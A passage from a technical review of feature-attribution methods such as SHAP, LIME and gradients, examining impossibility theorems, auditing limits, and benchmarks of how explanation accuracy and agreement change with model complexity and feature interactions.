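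The example also shows that a positive result about informativeness may be of little use. A tree with two levels of splits can return one value for x1 between 4 and 5.5, another between 5.5 and 6, and a third everywhere else. We can choose the third value so that a tree whose output rises at 5.5 has the same SHAP value at x1 = 5 as a tree whose output falls there. SHAP is informative for trees of this depth in Günther and colleagues' sense because it excludes some sets of outputs, but a user still can't tell from the SHAP value whether the output will rise or fall at 5.5.

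The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it, and Bilodeau and colleagues contrast it with the complete and linear methods. In the table, the gradient at x1 = 5 is 1 for A and D, −1 for B and 0 for C, which is correct each time. But it is reliable only for small steps. If the curvature is at most β, the gradient's sign is guaranteed to be right only for steps shorter than twice the slope divided by β. At (2.0003, 1), the gradient of r gives the wrong direction for any realistic step, while Integrated Gradients with a reference of (0, 0) gives x1 about 6, its contribution in f. Taimeskhanov and Garreau want to stop requiring completeness because it restricts the choice of attributions too much. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem provides another reason to stop requiring it, at least for users who want to know about small changes.

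### How much do worst cases matter?

Bilodeau and colleagues define sensitivity and specificity as the lowest probabilities of a correct answer over a whole class of models. A single pair of functions such as A and B is enough to bring their sum down to 1, even if a decision rule is right about every other model in the class. The theorem therefore shows that a user has no guarantee of beating a random guess, but users of SHAP may still do better than guessing on the models they meet. Nobody chose those models to defeat an explanation method, and training may favour functions much smoother than r or A. Eshbaugh's network for insurance costs, for example, was close to linear.

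Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments partly answer this objection. They tested attributions on models trained on real data and plotted the results as ROC curves, which show a test's sensitivity against its false alarm rate. Random guessing produces the diagonal. The curves for SHAP and Integrated Gradients were often close to it, so the failure is not confined to functions constructed for a proof. The curves do not show why the attributions failed. Sharp local changes in the models could be responsible, but so could the difference between a contribution and a slope. Even in a linear model, a feature below its average has a SHAP value with the opposite sign to its coefficient, so a user who reads the SHAP value as a slope will get the direction wrong.

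The objection about smoothness is weaker against Günther and colleagues, because their results concern what a user can conclude, and a user can't rely on a network's smoothness without knowing about it. A developer could measure how fast the gradients change and report this with the explanation. The measurement would be an estimate from a finite number of inputs, but people accept the same kind of evidence about a model's accuracy.

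Another reply is that explanations do not need guarantees to be useful. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, a post in a machine learning newsletter, criticises "explainability perfectionism", which in its extreme form rejects explanation methods because nobody has perfectly defined what they measure. The post accepts most of the specific criticisms, such as the lack of a definition of feature importance, but treats them mainly as guidance for research. Günther and colleagues partly agree. They consider explanations useful heuristics for exploring data and debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion may do little harm. They limit their warning to high-stakes decisions where people expect explanations to be reliable.

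This division is sensible if somebody checks the conclusions, as Radhakrishnan and colleagues did by altering the images they gave to their lipstick detector. The impossibility theorems do not count against using an explanation this way, because the evidence comes from the experiment. But a loan applicant who receives a list of SHAP values usually cannot run such an experiment.

### Asking the model directly

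Users can answer many of the questions they put to an attribution by evaluating the model directly. To find out whether raising x1 from 5 to 6 would raise the output, we can compare the model's outputs at the two values. These two evaluations distinguish A from B without any assumption about the model's complexity. On the rippled model r, raising x1 from 2 to 3 changes the output by 3, to within 0.002, whereas the gradient suggested a change of 11.1.

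A question about a whole neighbourhood takes more evaluations, because the user has to sample it. The number depends on how accurate and certain the answer has to be. For example, however complex the model is, about 400 random nearby inputs are enough to estimate the share of all nearby inputs that have a higher output to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that users should define their task concretely, because repeated evaluations can then outperform more complex attribution methods.

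Attributions are still useful when the user can query the model directly, because the user has to know what to ask. A model with 1,000 features has nearly 500,000 pairs of features that might interact, and an attribution can help the user decide what to ask first. Queries also give the model's output only at the inputs tested. Knowing the outputs at x1 = 5 and x1 = 6 does not determine the output at 5.5 without a further assumption about the model, and Günther and colleagues identified the same problem for explanations.

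Lack of access is the more serious obstacle, because the people affected by a decision usually can't query the model, and its owner may not want to help them. *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* gives the example of a company that refuses a loan. The company has little motive to disclose the real reason, because applicants could then make the smallest change that would reverse the decision.

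Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, studied whether outsiders could catch such a company by pooling the decisions and explanations they have received. They define a local explanation as a region around an input and a simple classifier that is supposed to match the model's decisions in that region. This definition covers anchors, gradients and LIME, but not SHAP, which doesn't specify a region. An auditor collects random inputs with their decisions and explanations, and tries to estimate how often the simple classifiers fail to match the model. To check an explanation, the auditor needs other inputs in its region, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the auditor needs more data as the regions shrink.

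With many features, the regions are often tiny. If a region covers half the range of each of 20 independent, evenly spread features, it contains about one input in a million. An auditor with 10,000 inputs would have about a 1% chance of finding any in such a region, so they could check very few explanations. Wide regions would make auditing easier, but a simple classifier is less likely to match a complex model over a wide region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that when regions are this small, users can't verify that the explanations aren't made up, even if they pool their data, and that an auditor would need greater access to the model, such as its parameters or training data.

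## How much accuracy do explanations lose as models become more complex?

The impossibility theorems describe worst cases. To find out how accurate explanations are in more typical cases, researchers build models whose correct explanations they know, make the models more complex, and score the explanations. The scores usually fall, but how far depends on what the researchers count as a correct explanation, which is harder to decide for a nonlinear model than for a linear one.

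### What is the right answer when features interact?

Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, trained a random forest to predict which passengers survived the sinking of the Titanic. For a two-year-old boy in second class, it gave a survival probability of 96%, which was 55.6 percentage points above the average prediction. They then fixed the boy's features one at a time and recorded how the average prediction changed, in percentage points:

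| Order of fixing | Sex | Class | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, class, age | −19.0 | −6.6 | +81.2 |
| Sex, age, class | −19.0 | +48.0 | +26.6 |

Both rows are correct, and each adds up to 55.6. Travelling in second class lowers the boy's chances in one row and raises them in the other, because in this forest the effect of class depends on age. SHAP averages over all such orders, which is only one convention for dividing up the interaction. A benchmark that used this average as the ground truth would guarantee SHAP a perfect score.

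Reporting the size of the interaction as well doesn't always help. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* gives an example with two features, x1 and x2, each high half the time. One model returns 1 if at least one feature is high, and another returns 1 only if both are. When both features are high in the first model, the SHAP value of x1 is 0.125 and the pairwise Shapley interaction is −0.25. Both values are the same in the second model when x1 is high and x2 is low, even though x2 alone guarantees an output of 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

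Interactions turned up often in an early count. Gosiewska and Biecek searched for them in 5,600 explanations, covering 28 datasets and four types of model. Their text puts the share of explanations with at least one interaction at about 71%, but the counts in their own tables give 36%:

| Model | Explanations with an interaction |
|---|---|
| Boosted trees, depth 1 | 15% |
| Boosted trees, depth 2 | 33% |
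| Boosted trees, depth 3 | 46% |
| Random forest | 51% |

The share rises with the depth of the trees, as expected. The first row should be zero, because trees of depth 1 use one feature each and their sum is additive. The output scale is a likely cause of the nonzero value, since boosted classifiers add up their trees on the log-odds scale, and converting log odds to probabilities creates interactions. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute it to correlations in the data, but these can't be the cause, because their procedure fixes features without regard to correlations and gives exactly zero for any additive function.

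### Scoring groups of features

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, found a way to score explanations without dividing up the interactions. Each of their models is a sum of effects, some involving one feature and some involving several. Their algorithm, MatchEffects, works as follows:

1. List the effects in the model and the effects in the explanation.
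2. Link every model effect to every explanation effect that shares a feature with it.
3. Within each linked group, compare the model's total contribution with the explanation's total.

In the model 3x1 − 2x2 + 4x1x2 + x3, the product term links x1 and x2, so they form one group, and x3 forms its own. If the features are independent and average zero, then at the input (2, 1, 5) the first group contributes 6 − 2 + 8 = 12 and the second contributes 5. SHAP gives x1 a value of 10 and x2 a value of 2, which correctly add up to 12. An explanation that gave them 100 and −88 would get the same score, because those values also add up to 12.

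Carmichael and Scheirer convert every explanation to the same units before comparing anything. They criticise two earlier papers for comparing the raw output of LIME and SHAP with the coefficients of a regression. Suppose the model is 3x1, where x1 has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 10, and the input is x1 = 7. LIME standardises its inputs, so a perfect LIME explanation returns 30, while a perfect SHAP explanation returns 3 × (7 − 5) = 6. Both look wrong when compared with the coefficient, 3. Dividing the LIME value by 10 and multiplying by 7 gives 21, which is the feature's true contribution, 3 × 7. Adding the feature's average contribution, 15, to the SHAP value also gives 21.

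These conversions are fair for linear effects but favour SHAP for curved ones. If the effect is x² and the input is 3, the best straight line near the input is 6x − 9. Slope times value is 18, twice the true contribution of 9, because the −9 is in the line's constant, which isn't attributed to any feature. LIME therefore scores worse even when its slope is exactly right. SHAP avoids this because Carmichael and Scheirer add back the true average of each effect.

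Exact SHAP values would score perfectly on all of these models, however many interactions they contained. Within any group, the SHAP values add up to the group's contribution minus its average, and the conversion adds the average back. SHAP's errors in this test therefore come from how the values are computed, for example from sampling subsets of features instead of evaluating every subset.

### Two thousand synthetic models

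Carmichael and Scheirer generated 2,000 formulas with between 2 and 1,024 features, some of them unused. The formulas combined operations such as logarithms, sines and quotients, with interactions of two or three features. Besides LIME and SHAP, the experiment covered three other methods:

- Partial dependence fixes one feature and averages the model's output over the data.
- SHAPR is a version of SHAP that respects correlations.
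- MAPLE fits a linear surrogate, like LIME, but uses a random forest to decide which cases count as close to the input.

Every method's average error grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features per interaction. SHAP had the smallest errors. LIME failed to explain most of the models, and the models with many features that it did explain were simple, which is the only reason it seemed to improve with more features.

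| Method | Models explained |
|---|---|
| SHAP | 91% |
| Partial dependence | 82% |
| MAPLE | 80% |
| SHAPR | 40% |
| LIME | 39% |

Some methods failed because they changed an input to a value where the formula was undefined, for example one that required the logarithm of a negative number. Others ran out of memory or time. The averages for different methods are therefore taken over different sets of models.

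Part of the growth in error also comes from how error was measured. One of the two measures, the Euclidean distance between the explained and true contributions, increases with the number of features even if each contribution is just as accurate. If every contribution is off by 0.1, the distance is 0.2 with four features and 3.2 with 1,024. The other measure, cosine distance, avoids this by comparing only the proportions of the contributions. It is 0 when the proportions match and 1 when the two lists are unrelated.

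SHAPR did much worse than SHAP on interactions, which surprised Carmichael and Scheirer. The features in this experiment were independent, so both methods were estimating the same values. SHAPR's extra error must come from its harder estimation, since it has to learn from the data that the features are uncorrelated.

### Additive splines and small networks

Carmichael and Scheirer also trained two kinds of models on real data. One summed smooth curves called splines, and the other summed the outputs of small neural networks. For each tabular dataset, both kinds used the same features and interactions. The table gives the average cosine distance.

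| Data and model | LIME | MAPLE | Partial dependence | SHAPR | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices, splines | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.340 | 0.111 | 0.001 |
| Boston house prices, network | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.278 | 0.209 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS reoffending risk, splines | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.821 | – | 0.000 |
| COMPAS reoffending risk, network | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.328 | – | 0.001 |
| FICO home-equity credit, splines | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.795 | – | 0.003 |
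| FICO home-equity credit, network | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.761 | – | 0.001 |
| MNIST digits, network | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.660 | 0.175 | 0.049 |

These errors can matter, as with a feature in the Boston data that is derived from the proportion of Black residents in a town. SHAP closely tracked the feature's effect on the network's predictions, but LIME captured only the average effect and MAPLE did not detect it.

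Replacing splines with networks, which many people would call more complex, did not reliably increase the error. LIME, MAPLE and partial dependence all did worse on the splines than on the networks, possibly because the splines had more bends, which a straight line fits badly. SHAP's errors were tiny on both, and SHAPR did worse on the Boston network than on the Boston splines.

This weakens Carmichael and Scheirer's conclusion that a method that does poorly on these models should not be expected to do well on ordinary black boxes, which contain more interactions. LIME's error on the FICO data fell from 0.949 to 0.193 when small networks replaced the splines and the interactions stayed the same. Its error on the splines therefore poorly predicted its error even on these small networks.

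Partial dependence should have done better on the additive parts of these models. For an additive model, each partial dependence curve equals the feature's own function plus a constant. Carmichael and Scheirer describe no correction for that constant, and they note that some of the explained curves had the right shape but were shifted up or down. Some of the error attributed to partial dependence may therefore come from the constant, which is another problem of units.

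### From a linear rule to products

*AGOP-IxG* keeps the number of features at 20 and changes the rule that generates the labels. Each rule computes three scores and picks the class with the highest one:

| Task | Scores |
|---|---|
| Linear | Three weighted sums of the same five features |
| Sparse nonlinear | sin(x1) + x2²; x3x4 + x5; cos(x1 + x2) + x4² |
| Interactions | x1x2 + x3; x4x5 + x6; x1x4 + x2x5 |

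The benchmark trains the same type of network on each task and compares its explanations with gradient times input computed on the rule. In the next table, the first number is the rank correlation between the two, and the number in brackets is the share of attribution given to irrelevant features. The last row is calculated from the formulas, as explained below.

| Method | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interactions |
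|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 (7%) | 0.52 (24%) | 0.53 (40%) |
| LIME | 0.70 (17%) | 0.36 (62%) | 0.23 (63%) |
| SHAP | 0.64 (16%) | 0.51 (41%) | 0.47 (50%) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 (25%) | 0.40 (45%) | 0.43 (53%) |
| Gradient times input | 0.52 (30%) | 0.40 (46%) | 0.43 (54%) |
| Highest realistic correlation | 0.76 | 0.52–0.62 | 0.62–0.70 |

Every method scored lower on the two nonlinear tasks than on the linear one, but a nearly perfect explanation would too. In the correct answer, all the irrelevant features tie at zero. A trained network responds at least slightly to every feature, so an explanation gives the irrelevant ones small, unequal values, and rank correlation penalises these broken ties. On the linear task, an explanation that ranked the five relevant features perfectly, with the other 15 below them, would score only 0.76. On the nonlinear tasks, each class's score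 uses between two and four features, so more features tie and this limit is lower. This assumes that the correct answer uses only the chosen class's score, as it does on the linear task. The lower limit may entirely explain SHAP's fall from 0.64 to 0.51 between the first two tasks.

LIME's accuracy fell so far on the interaction task that it did only slightly better than an explanation that treated all 20 features alike. Such an explanation would give 70% of the attribution to irrelevant features, and LIME gave them 63%. LIME's wide default neighbourhood is a likely reason. The effect of x1 on x1x2 is positive when x2 is above zero and negative when it is below. If LIME's samples are spread evenly around zero, these effects cancel and the fitted slope for x1 is close to zero.

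The choice of correct answer also favours gradient methods. For the score sin(x1) + x2² at x1 = 1.5 and x2 = 1, gradient times input gives 0.11 and 2, so x2 ranks first. If the features are independent and distributed symmetrically around zero with variance 1, the SHAP values are 1 and 0, so x1 ranks first. SHAP would lose points here even if it explained the rule itself without error. The score has no interaction between features, so curvature alone can make two correct attributions rank them differently.

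LIME's weakness did not appear in tests on real data. The correct attributions are unknown for the census income and credit card default datasets, so *AGOP-IxG* replaced the highest-ranked features with their averages, retrained the network and measured how much accuracy fell. All five methods were nearly tied, and LIME did slightly better than the others on the credit card data. These datasets may depend less on products of features than the synthetic task does. The test also averages the attributions over many cases, which could hide errors in single explanations.

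### Is the explanation wrong, or the model?

The scores in *AGOP-IxG* combine errors in the explanations with errors in the network. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* separates the two by running each test twice, first on explanations of the true function and then on explanations of a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network fitted to noisy samples from that function.

The eight scenarios include an additive function, one or two products, an exclusive-or, a product of three features, and a product that applies only when another feature is high. The task is to find which pairs of features interact. The paper compares its method with k-SII, which extends Shapley values to pairs. The table shows the average share of true pairs that each method found in the seven scenarios with interactions.

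| Model explained | The paper's method | k-SII |
|---|---|---|
| True function | 99.8% | 100% |
| Random forest | 89.1% | 94.4% |
| Boosted trees | 91.1% | 94.3% |
| Neural network | 85.6% | 94.8% |

When the methods explained the true functions, interactions caused almost no errors, because both methods can report them. The errors appeared when the methods explained fitted models. With eight features, k-SII can evaluate every subset, so its loss of five or six percentage points probably comes mostly from the models, which miss some interactions and contain others that the true functions lack. For instance, random forests fitted to the additive function contained spurious interactions of up to about 4–7% of the output's standard deviation. An explanation that reports these interactions describes the forest accurately but is still wrong about the function. The paper's own method lost more,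 mainly because its sampling noise could hide weak interactions.

### What an additive explanation has to leave out

Methods that return one number per feature have a further limit that better computation cannot remove. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measure it by trying to rebuild the model from its explanation. They turn each method's output into one curve per feature, showing how the feature's effect changes with its value. They then predict the model's output for a new case by adding up the effects read from these curves. The score is the share of the variance in the model's outputs that these predictions reproduce.

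They prove that if the features are independent, adding up the partial dependence curves gives the best possible additive summary of a model. The model h(x) = 3x1 − 2x2 + 4x1x2 shows why something is still missing. Suppose its features are independent, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1:

1. For any fixed x1, the product 4x1x2 averages zero over x2, and the same is true with the features swapped.
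2. The product is therefore uncorrelated with every function of x1 alone and every function of x2 alone, so no sum of such functions can reproduce any part of it.
3. The three terms have variances of 9, 4 and 16. The best additive explanation misses 16/29, or 55%, of the variance.

Selbæk and Hammer generated five datasets in which interactions accounted for 0%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 75% of the signal. If a model learns the signal exactly, the best possible score for an additive explanation falls from 100% on the first dataset to 25% on the last. SHAP came close to this limit, and its average score across the five datasets was only half a percentage point below that of partial dependence.

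Correlated features alone can make an explanation much less accurate. In another series, Selbæk and Hammer fixed the weight on interactions and made the features more correlated. At a correlation of 0.85, partial dependence reproduced about 90% of the variance of the tree models, but only 54% for a neural network and 62% for a support vector machine. Rescaling each curve by the best single factor brought all four models to between 80% and 95%. Selbæk and Hammer suggest, without having tested it, that partial dependence evaluates the model at combinations of features that hardly ever occur, where smooth models can return extreme values.

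On 13 real datasets, the methods scored as follows:

| Method | Curves as given | Curves rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 80% | 82% |
| Partial dependence | 70% | 81% |
| LIME | 54% | 76% |

LIME lost accuracy mostly because its penalty on large coefficients shrinks all the effects, so a user who only needs the shape of an effect loses much less than one who relies on its size. Selbæk and Hammer left one dataset out of the averages because partial dependence failed so badly on one of that dataset's models that it dominated the results. The test scores curves averaged over many cases, so its results are weak evidence of how accurate any single explanation is.

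The missing interactions hardly affected predictions of the real outcomes. On the classification datasets, Selbæk and Hammer measured how often a predictor scored a random positive case above a random negative one. The original models did so 91.7% of the time, the SHAP curves 89.5%, and an additive spline model trained directly on the data 90.0%. An explanation can thus miss a fifth of the variation in a model's outputs and still predict outcomes nearly as well as the model does. For these datasets, though, the additive model is a serious alternative to explaining a more complex one.

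### What counts as a complex model?

"Complexity" means the size and form of the formula in Carmichael and Scheirer's experiment, the rule behind the data in *AGOP-IxG*, the depth of the trees in Gosiewska and Biecek's count, and the share of variance due to interactions in Selbæk and Hammer's work. A model can be complex by one measure and simple by another. For example, a sum of 1,000 sharply bent curves has a long formula but no interactions. The share due to interactions also depends on the data as well as the model. For h, it is 55% if both features average 0 but 23% if they both average 1. So none of these results gives a general rate at which explanations lose accuracy as models become more complex.

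The networks in these experiments are also much simpler than the ones people usually want explained. Carmichael and Scheirer could find the correct explanation for their digit classifier because they shrank the images to 12 × 10 pixels and connected each first-layer unit to only two of them. An ordinary image network can combine any pixels, so MatchEffects would put them all in one group and compare only the totals. Any method whose attributions add up to the output would then pass. Carmichael and Scheirer recognise this problem and report a second score for how informative the grouping is. XAI-TRIS, the set of generated images with known shapes, can be used with ordinary networks, but it shows only which pixels determine the class, not how a network used them.

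For deployed networks, researchers have to rely on scores that don't require knowing the correct explanation, and some of these are unreliable. Selbæk and Hammer tested six such scores by damaging explanations, for example by shuffling the values along each curve. Their own score and faithfulness correlation ranked the original above the shuffled version more than 99% of the time. Infidelity, a widely used score based on small changes to the input, did so only 35% of the time. Two scores that favor explanations concentrated on few features also usually ranked the shuffled version above the original. On such scores, explanations could appear to improve as models became more complex even if they were getting worse.

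## Are explanations less stable and less consistent for more complex models?

Researchers can also compare explanations with one another without knowing the correct explanation. They can run a method twice on the same prediction, explain the predictions for two nearly identical inputs, or apply several methods to one prediction. The explanations tend to differ more when the model is complex, but complexity is often not the main reason.

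### Repeated runs

LIME and most implementations of SHAP sample altered inputs at random, so their explanations vary between runs. In *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) tested whether this variation is larger for more complex models. They repeatedly explained 100 cases from each of two datasets. One contained the medical records of 768 patients, with eight features for predicting diabetes, and the other was synthetic, with 100 features. Their uncertainty score is 0 if every run ranks the features in the same order, and 1 if the rankings have nothing in common.

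The models were logistic regression, neural networks of several sizes, and two support vector machines, one with a flat boundary between the classes and one with a curved boundary. LIME's explanations varied most for the curved support vector machine, and Madaan and colleagues conclude that uncertainty rises considerably with complexity. But the explanations varied least for the small neural networks, which are more complex than the linear classifiers.

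They also propose a measure of complexity based on the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the classifier switches from one class to the other. For each case, they search randomly for points on the boundary and count how many are at most 5% farther from the case than the nearest one.

| Model | Diabetes data | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3.67 | 1.11 |
| Support vector machine, flat boundary | 4.2 | 1.03 |
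| Smaller neural network | 7.2 | 1.16 |
| Larger neural network | 21.6 | 1.21 |
| Support vector machine, curved boundary | 29.8 | 1.4 |

The correlation between this measure and the uncertainty was 0.836, apparently calculated from the five models in the diabetes column. With five models, a correlation this strong, in either direction, would still appear about 8% of the time if the two quantities were unrelated. The scores barely differ on the synthetic data. The count is also a rough measure, because infinitely many points on a flat boundary meet the 5% condition, and the score depends on how many of them the search finds.

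The proposed mechanism is plausible, though. If two stretches of the boundary are about equally close to an input but face different directions, LIME's samples may cross the first more often in one run and the second more often in the next, which would change the explanation. Madaan and colleagues predicted that an explanation would be stable if the second-nearest boundary point was at least 5% farther away than the nearest. About nine in ten of the explanations they predicted to be stable were stable, and they identified about nine in ten of the stable ones.

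Nonlinearity also increases the variation more directly. The typical error in a surrogate's coefficient is roughly

(typical size of the output the surrogate misses) / (spread of the feature × √number of samples).

A linear fit has larger errors when the model is strongly curved, so its coefficients vary more between runs. But users can halve this variation by drawing four times as many samples, however complex the model is. Gradients don't involve sampling, so they are the same on every run, even for very deep networks. Variation between runs therefore shows how precisely the software has computed an explanation, not how useful the explanation is.

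### Nearby inputs and the decision boundary

More samples don't help if the correct explanation itself changes sharply between similar inputs. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi et al., 2022) gives the example of two patients with similar cholesterol levels and sodium intake who receive the same diagnosis. If the decision boundary near them is jagged, the top feature by gradient may be cholesterol for one patient and sodium for the other. With a smoother boundary, it is the same for both.

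Their method, GPEC, treats two explanations as less informative about each other when the boundary between them is more complex:

1. Sample points on the decision boundary and estimate the distance between each pair, travelling along the boundary.
2. Convert each distance into a similarity, exp(−λ × distance), where λ is a setting.
3. Define the similarity of two inputs as the average similarity of the boundary points near them.
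4. Use these similarities to predict the explanation at a new input from the explanations at other inputs, and report the variance of that prediction as the uncertainty.

On a flat boundary, the distance between two points is the length of the straight line joining them. If that distance is 1 and λ = 1, the similarity is 0.37. If the boundary bends so much that the route along it has length 3, the similarity falls to 0.05. Hill and colleagues prove that bending a boundary made of flat pieces always lowers the similarity between inputs.

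The uncertainty therefore rises with the complexity of the boundary by construction. The variance formula includes the similarities and the explanations' sampling noise, but not the explanations' values, so GPEC can report high uncertainty for a group of inputs whose explanations are identical. High uncertainty is a reasonable warning that explanations might change nearby, but it isn't evidence that they do.

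GPEC's uncertainty estimates can still reveal a risk that other measures miss. Hill and colleagues built a classifier whose boundary oscillates rapidly in the middle of the input space and is smoother elsewhere. GPEC's uncertainty was highest in the middle, while BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, versions of LIME and SHAP that estimate their own sampling error, gave nearly the same uncertainty everywhere.

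### How depth shatters gradients

The gradient of a ReLU network gives true coefficients only within the linear region where the same units stay active, meaning that their weighted sums stay positive. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied how strongly the gradient at one input is related to the gradient at another in untrained networks. For a plain network, in which each layer feeds only the next, the argument is as follows:

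1. The gradient is a sum over all the paths through the network. A path adds the product of its weights if every unit on it is active, and nothing otherwise.
2. The weights are random and average zero, so different paths are uncorrelated. The correlation between the gradients at two inputs is therefore the share of the paths active for one input that are also active for the other.
3. Suppose half the units in each layer are active for each input, and a quarter are active for both. A unit that is active for one input then has a 50% chance of being active for the other.
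4. A path through L layers therefore stays active with probability 1/2^L, which is the correlation.

In a residual network, each layer adds its output to its input, so part of the signal skips the layer and is never switched off. This raises the factor per layer from 1/2 to 3/4.

| Layers | Plain network | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.06 |
| 24 | 0.00000006 | 0.001 |

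Residual networks usually include batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values using their average and spread over a batch of examples. With batch normalisation, the correlation between the gradients at different inputs falls much more slowly, in proportion to 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. For 100 layers the correlation is about 0.1, or about 0.7 if the network also multiplies each layer's output by 0.1 before adding it to the layer's input. At a correlation of 0.7, the gradient at one input accounts for about half of the variance of the gradient at another. This share drops to 1% at a correlation of 0.1, and to almost nothing in a deep plain network.

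The theorem describes typical pairs of inputs rather than very close ones. Step 3 treats the two inputs as if separate coin flips decided which units each one activates, but two inputs in the same linear region have identical gradients. To examine closer inputs, Balduzzi and colleagues plotted the gradients of single-input networks at 256 evenly spaced values between −2 and 2, about 0.016 apart. Neighbouring values had similar gradients in a network with one hidden layer, but the gradients of a 24-layer network looked like random noise.

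These results don't show that trained networks have shattered gradients. Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce shattering, and they leave open how shattering affects training. Depth alone may not be enough to cause shattering. In deep plain networks without batch normalisation, many units were either on for every input or off for every input, and a unit that is always on behaves linearly.

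Where gradients do shatter, a gradient is still the correct coefficient vector at its own input. But as with the rippled model r, it can't be used to predict the effect of a realistic change. If the slopes are close to random noise, SmoothGrad's average of them will be small, correctly indicating that the output has little overall trend over the range sampled.

### Different methods on the same prediction

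Methods that return slopes and methods that return contributions can rank features differently even on a linear model, so some disagreement is not caused by complexity. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods, 21 of whom had encountered disagreement between methods. Almost all said that raw numbers from different methods are not comparable. They instead compare which features rank highest, in what order and with which signs, and Krishna and colleagues based six measures of agreement on these answers.

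They compared LIME, SHAP, the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input on two tabular datasets. COMPAS has seven features for predicting a defendant's risk score, and German Credit has 20 for predicting whether a borrower is a bad risk. When a method used sampling, they drew enough samples for its explanations to stabilize, so variation between runs had little effect.

They describe the disagreement for a neural network with four hidden layers as "similar or stronger" compared with logistic regression, and suggest that it may grow with complexity. This is weak evidence, because learning a complex function offered little advantage on either dataset. The network was no more accurate than logistic regression on COMPAS (84% for both) and less accurate on German Credit (70% against 74%).

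The choice of methods had a clearer effect. For both types of model, the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Han and colleagues found the same division between methods that measure slopes and methods that measure contributions.

The number of features also affects how much explanations agree. Rank agreement, one of the measures, is the share of top features that two explanations put in the same position. For two random rankings, it averages 1 divided by the number of features, which is 0.14 for COMPAS, 0.05 for German Credit, and 0.02 for news sentences, which have about 44 words to rank. Krishna and colleagues found rank agreement below 0.1 for most pairs of methods on a network that classified news, but part of the drop from the tabular datasets would occur even if the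 methods were equally consistent on both.

Results for the image network, an 18-layer ResNet, suggest that model complexity alone explains little of the disagreement between explanations. LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when applied to large patches of each image, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 when applied to single pixels. The model was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the methods and the size of the features.

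Koenen and Wright used simulated data with 12 features to test their explanation that methods disagree because they measure effects from different baselines. Each feature added its own linear, piecewise linear or discontinuous effect to the outcome. For each feature, they calculated the correlation between its attributions and its true effects over 1,000 test cases. Differences in baseline and scale don't affect this correlation.

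By this score, Integrated Gradients with the average input as its reference and the methods based on Shapley values were accurate for all types of effect, linear and nonlinear. Gradient times input did well on linear effects but was less accurate and less consistent on nonlinear ones. It multiplies the slope at the input by the input's distance from zero, as if the slope were constant over that distance.

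The experiments included no interactions, so these results support the baseline explanation only for additive data. On the product x1x2, SHAP and occlusion disagree even when they use the same baseline.

They also found that a method can fail one test and excel at another. The gradient was almost useless for estimating contributions, but when effects were linear, it separated 10 relevant features from 10 irrelevant ones almost perfectly. If it disagrees with SHAP, neither method has necessarily failed. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct until someone has stated the assumptions behind each.

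Data scientists often use other criteria to choose between conflicting explanations. When Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people such explanations for the COMPAS dataset and asked which they would rely on, about a third of the reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned whether the explanation matched intuition.

Explanations do not reliably disagree more on complex data either. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compared datasets with different numbers of features, correlations and interactions. Each additional interaction was associated with a 16.9% fall in agreement between predictions. Agreement between explanations was related to these properties more weakly and less systematically.

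### Training for smoothness or agreement

Developers can also change the model so that its explanations vary less, for example by replacing the ReLU with a smooth approximation called softplus, log(1 + exp(βx))/β. Between x = −0.1 and x = 0.1, the slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, while the slope of softplus with β = 1 rises only from 0.475 to 0.525. A smaller β makes the change even more gradual. This limits the network's curvature, as Günther and colleagues' theorem on gradients requires.

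With softplus, the model itself changes gradually, so its gradient describes the model over a wider range. SmoothGrad smooths only the explanation and leaves the jumps in the model.

Hill and colleagues measured uncertainty as they made models simpler or smoother. They penalised the number of leaves in boosted trees, and for neural networks they penalised large weights or reduced β. The table gives the average uncertainty for the least and most regularised versions.

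| Model and data | GPEC | BayesLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Trees, census income | 1.573 → 1.158 | 0.097 → 0.095 |
| Trees, online shopping | 0.209 → 0.092 | 0.098 → 0.093 |
| Trees, German Credit | 2.665 → 0.250 | 0.085 → 0.045 |
| Network, digits, weight penalty | 0.236 → 0.078 | 2.452 → 0.737 |
| Network, digits, softplus | 0.087 → 0.056 | 0.868 → 0.721 |
| Network, clothing, weight penalty | 0.378 → 0.063 | 2.605 → 0.666 |
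| Network, clothing, softplus | 0.112 → 0.061 | 1.178 → 0.779 |

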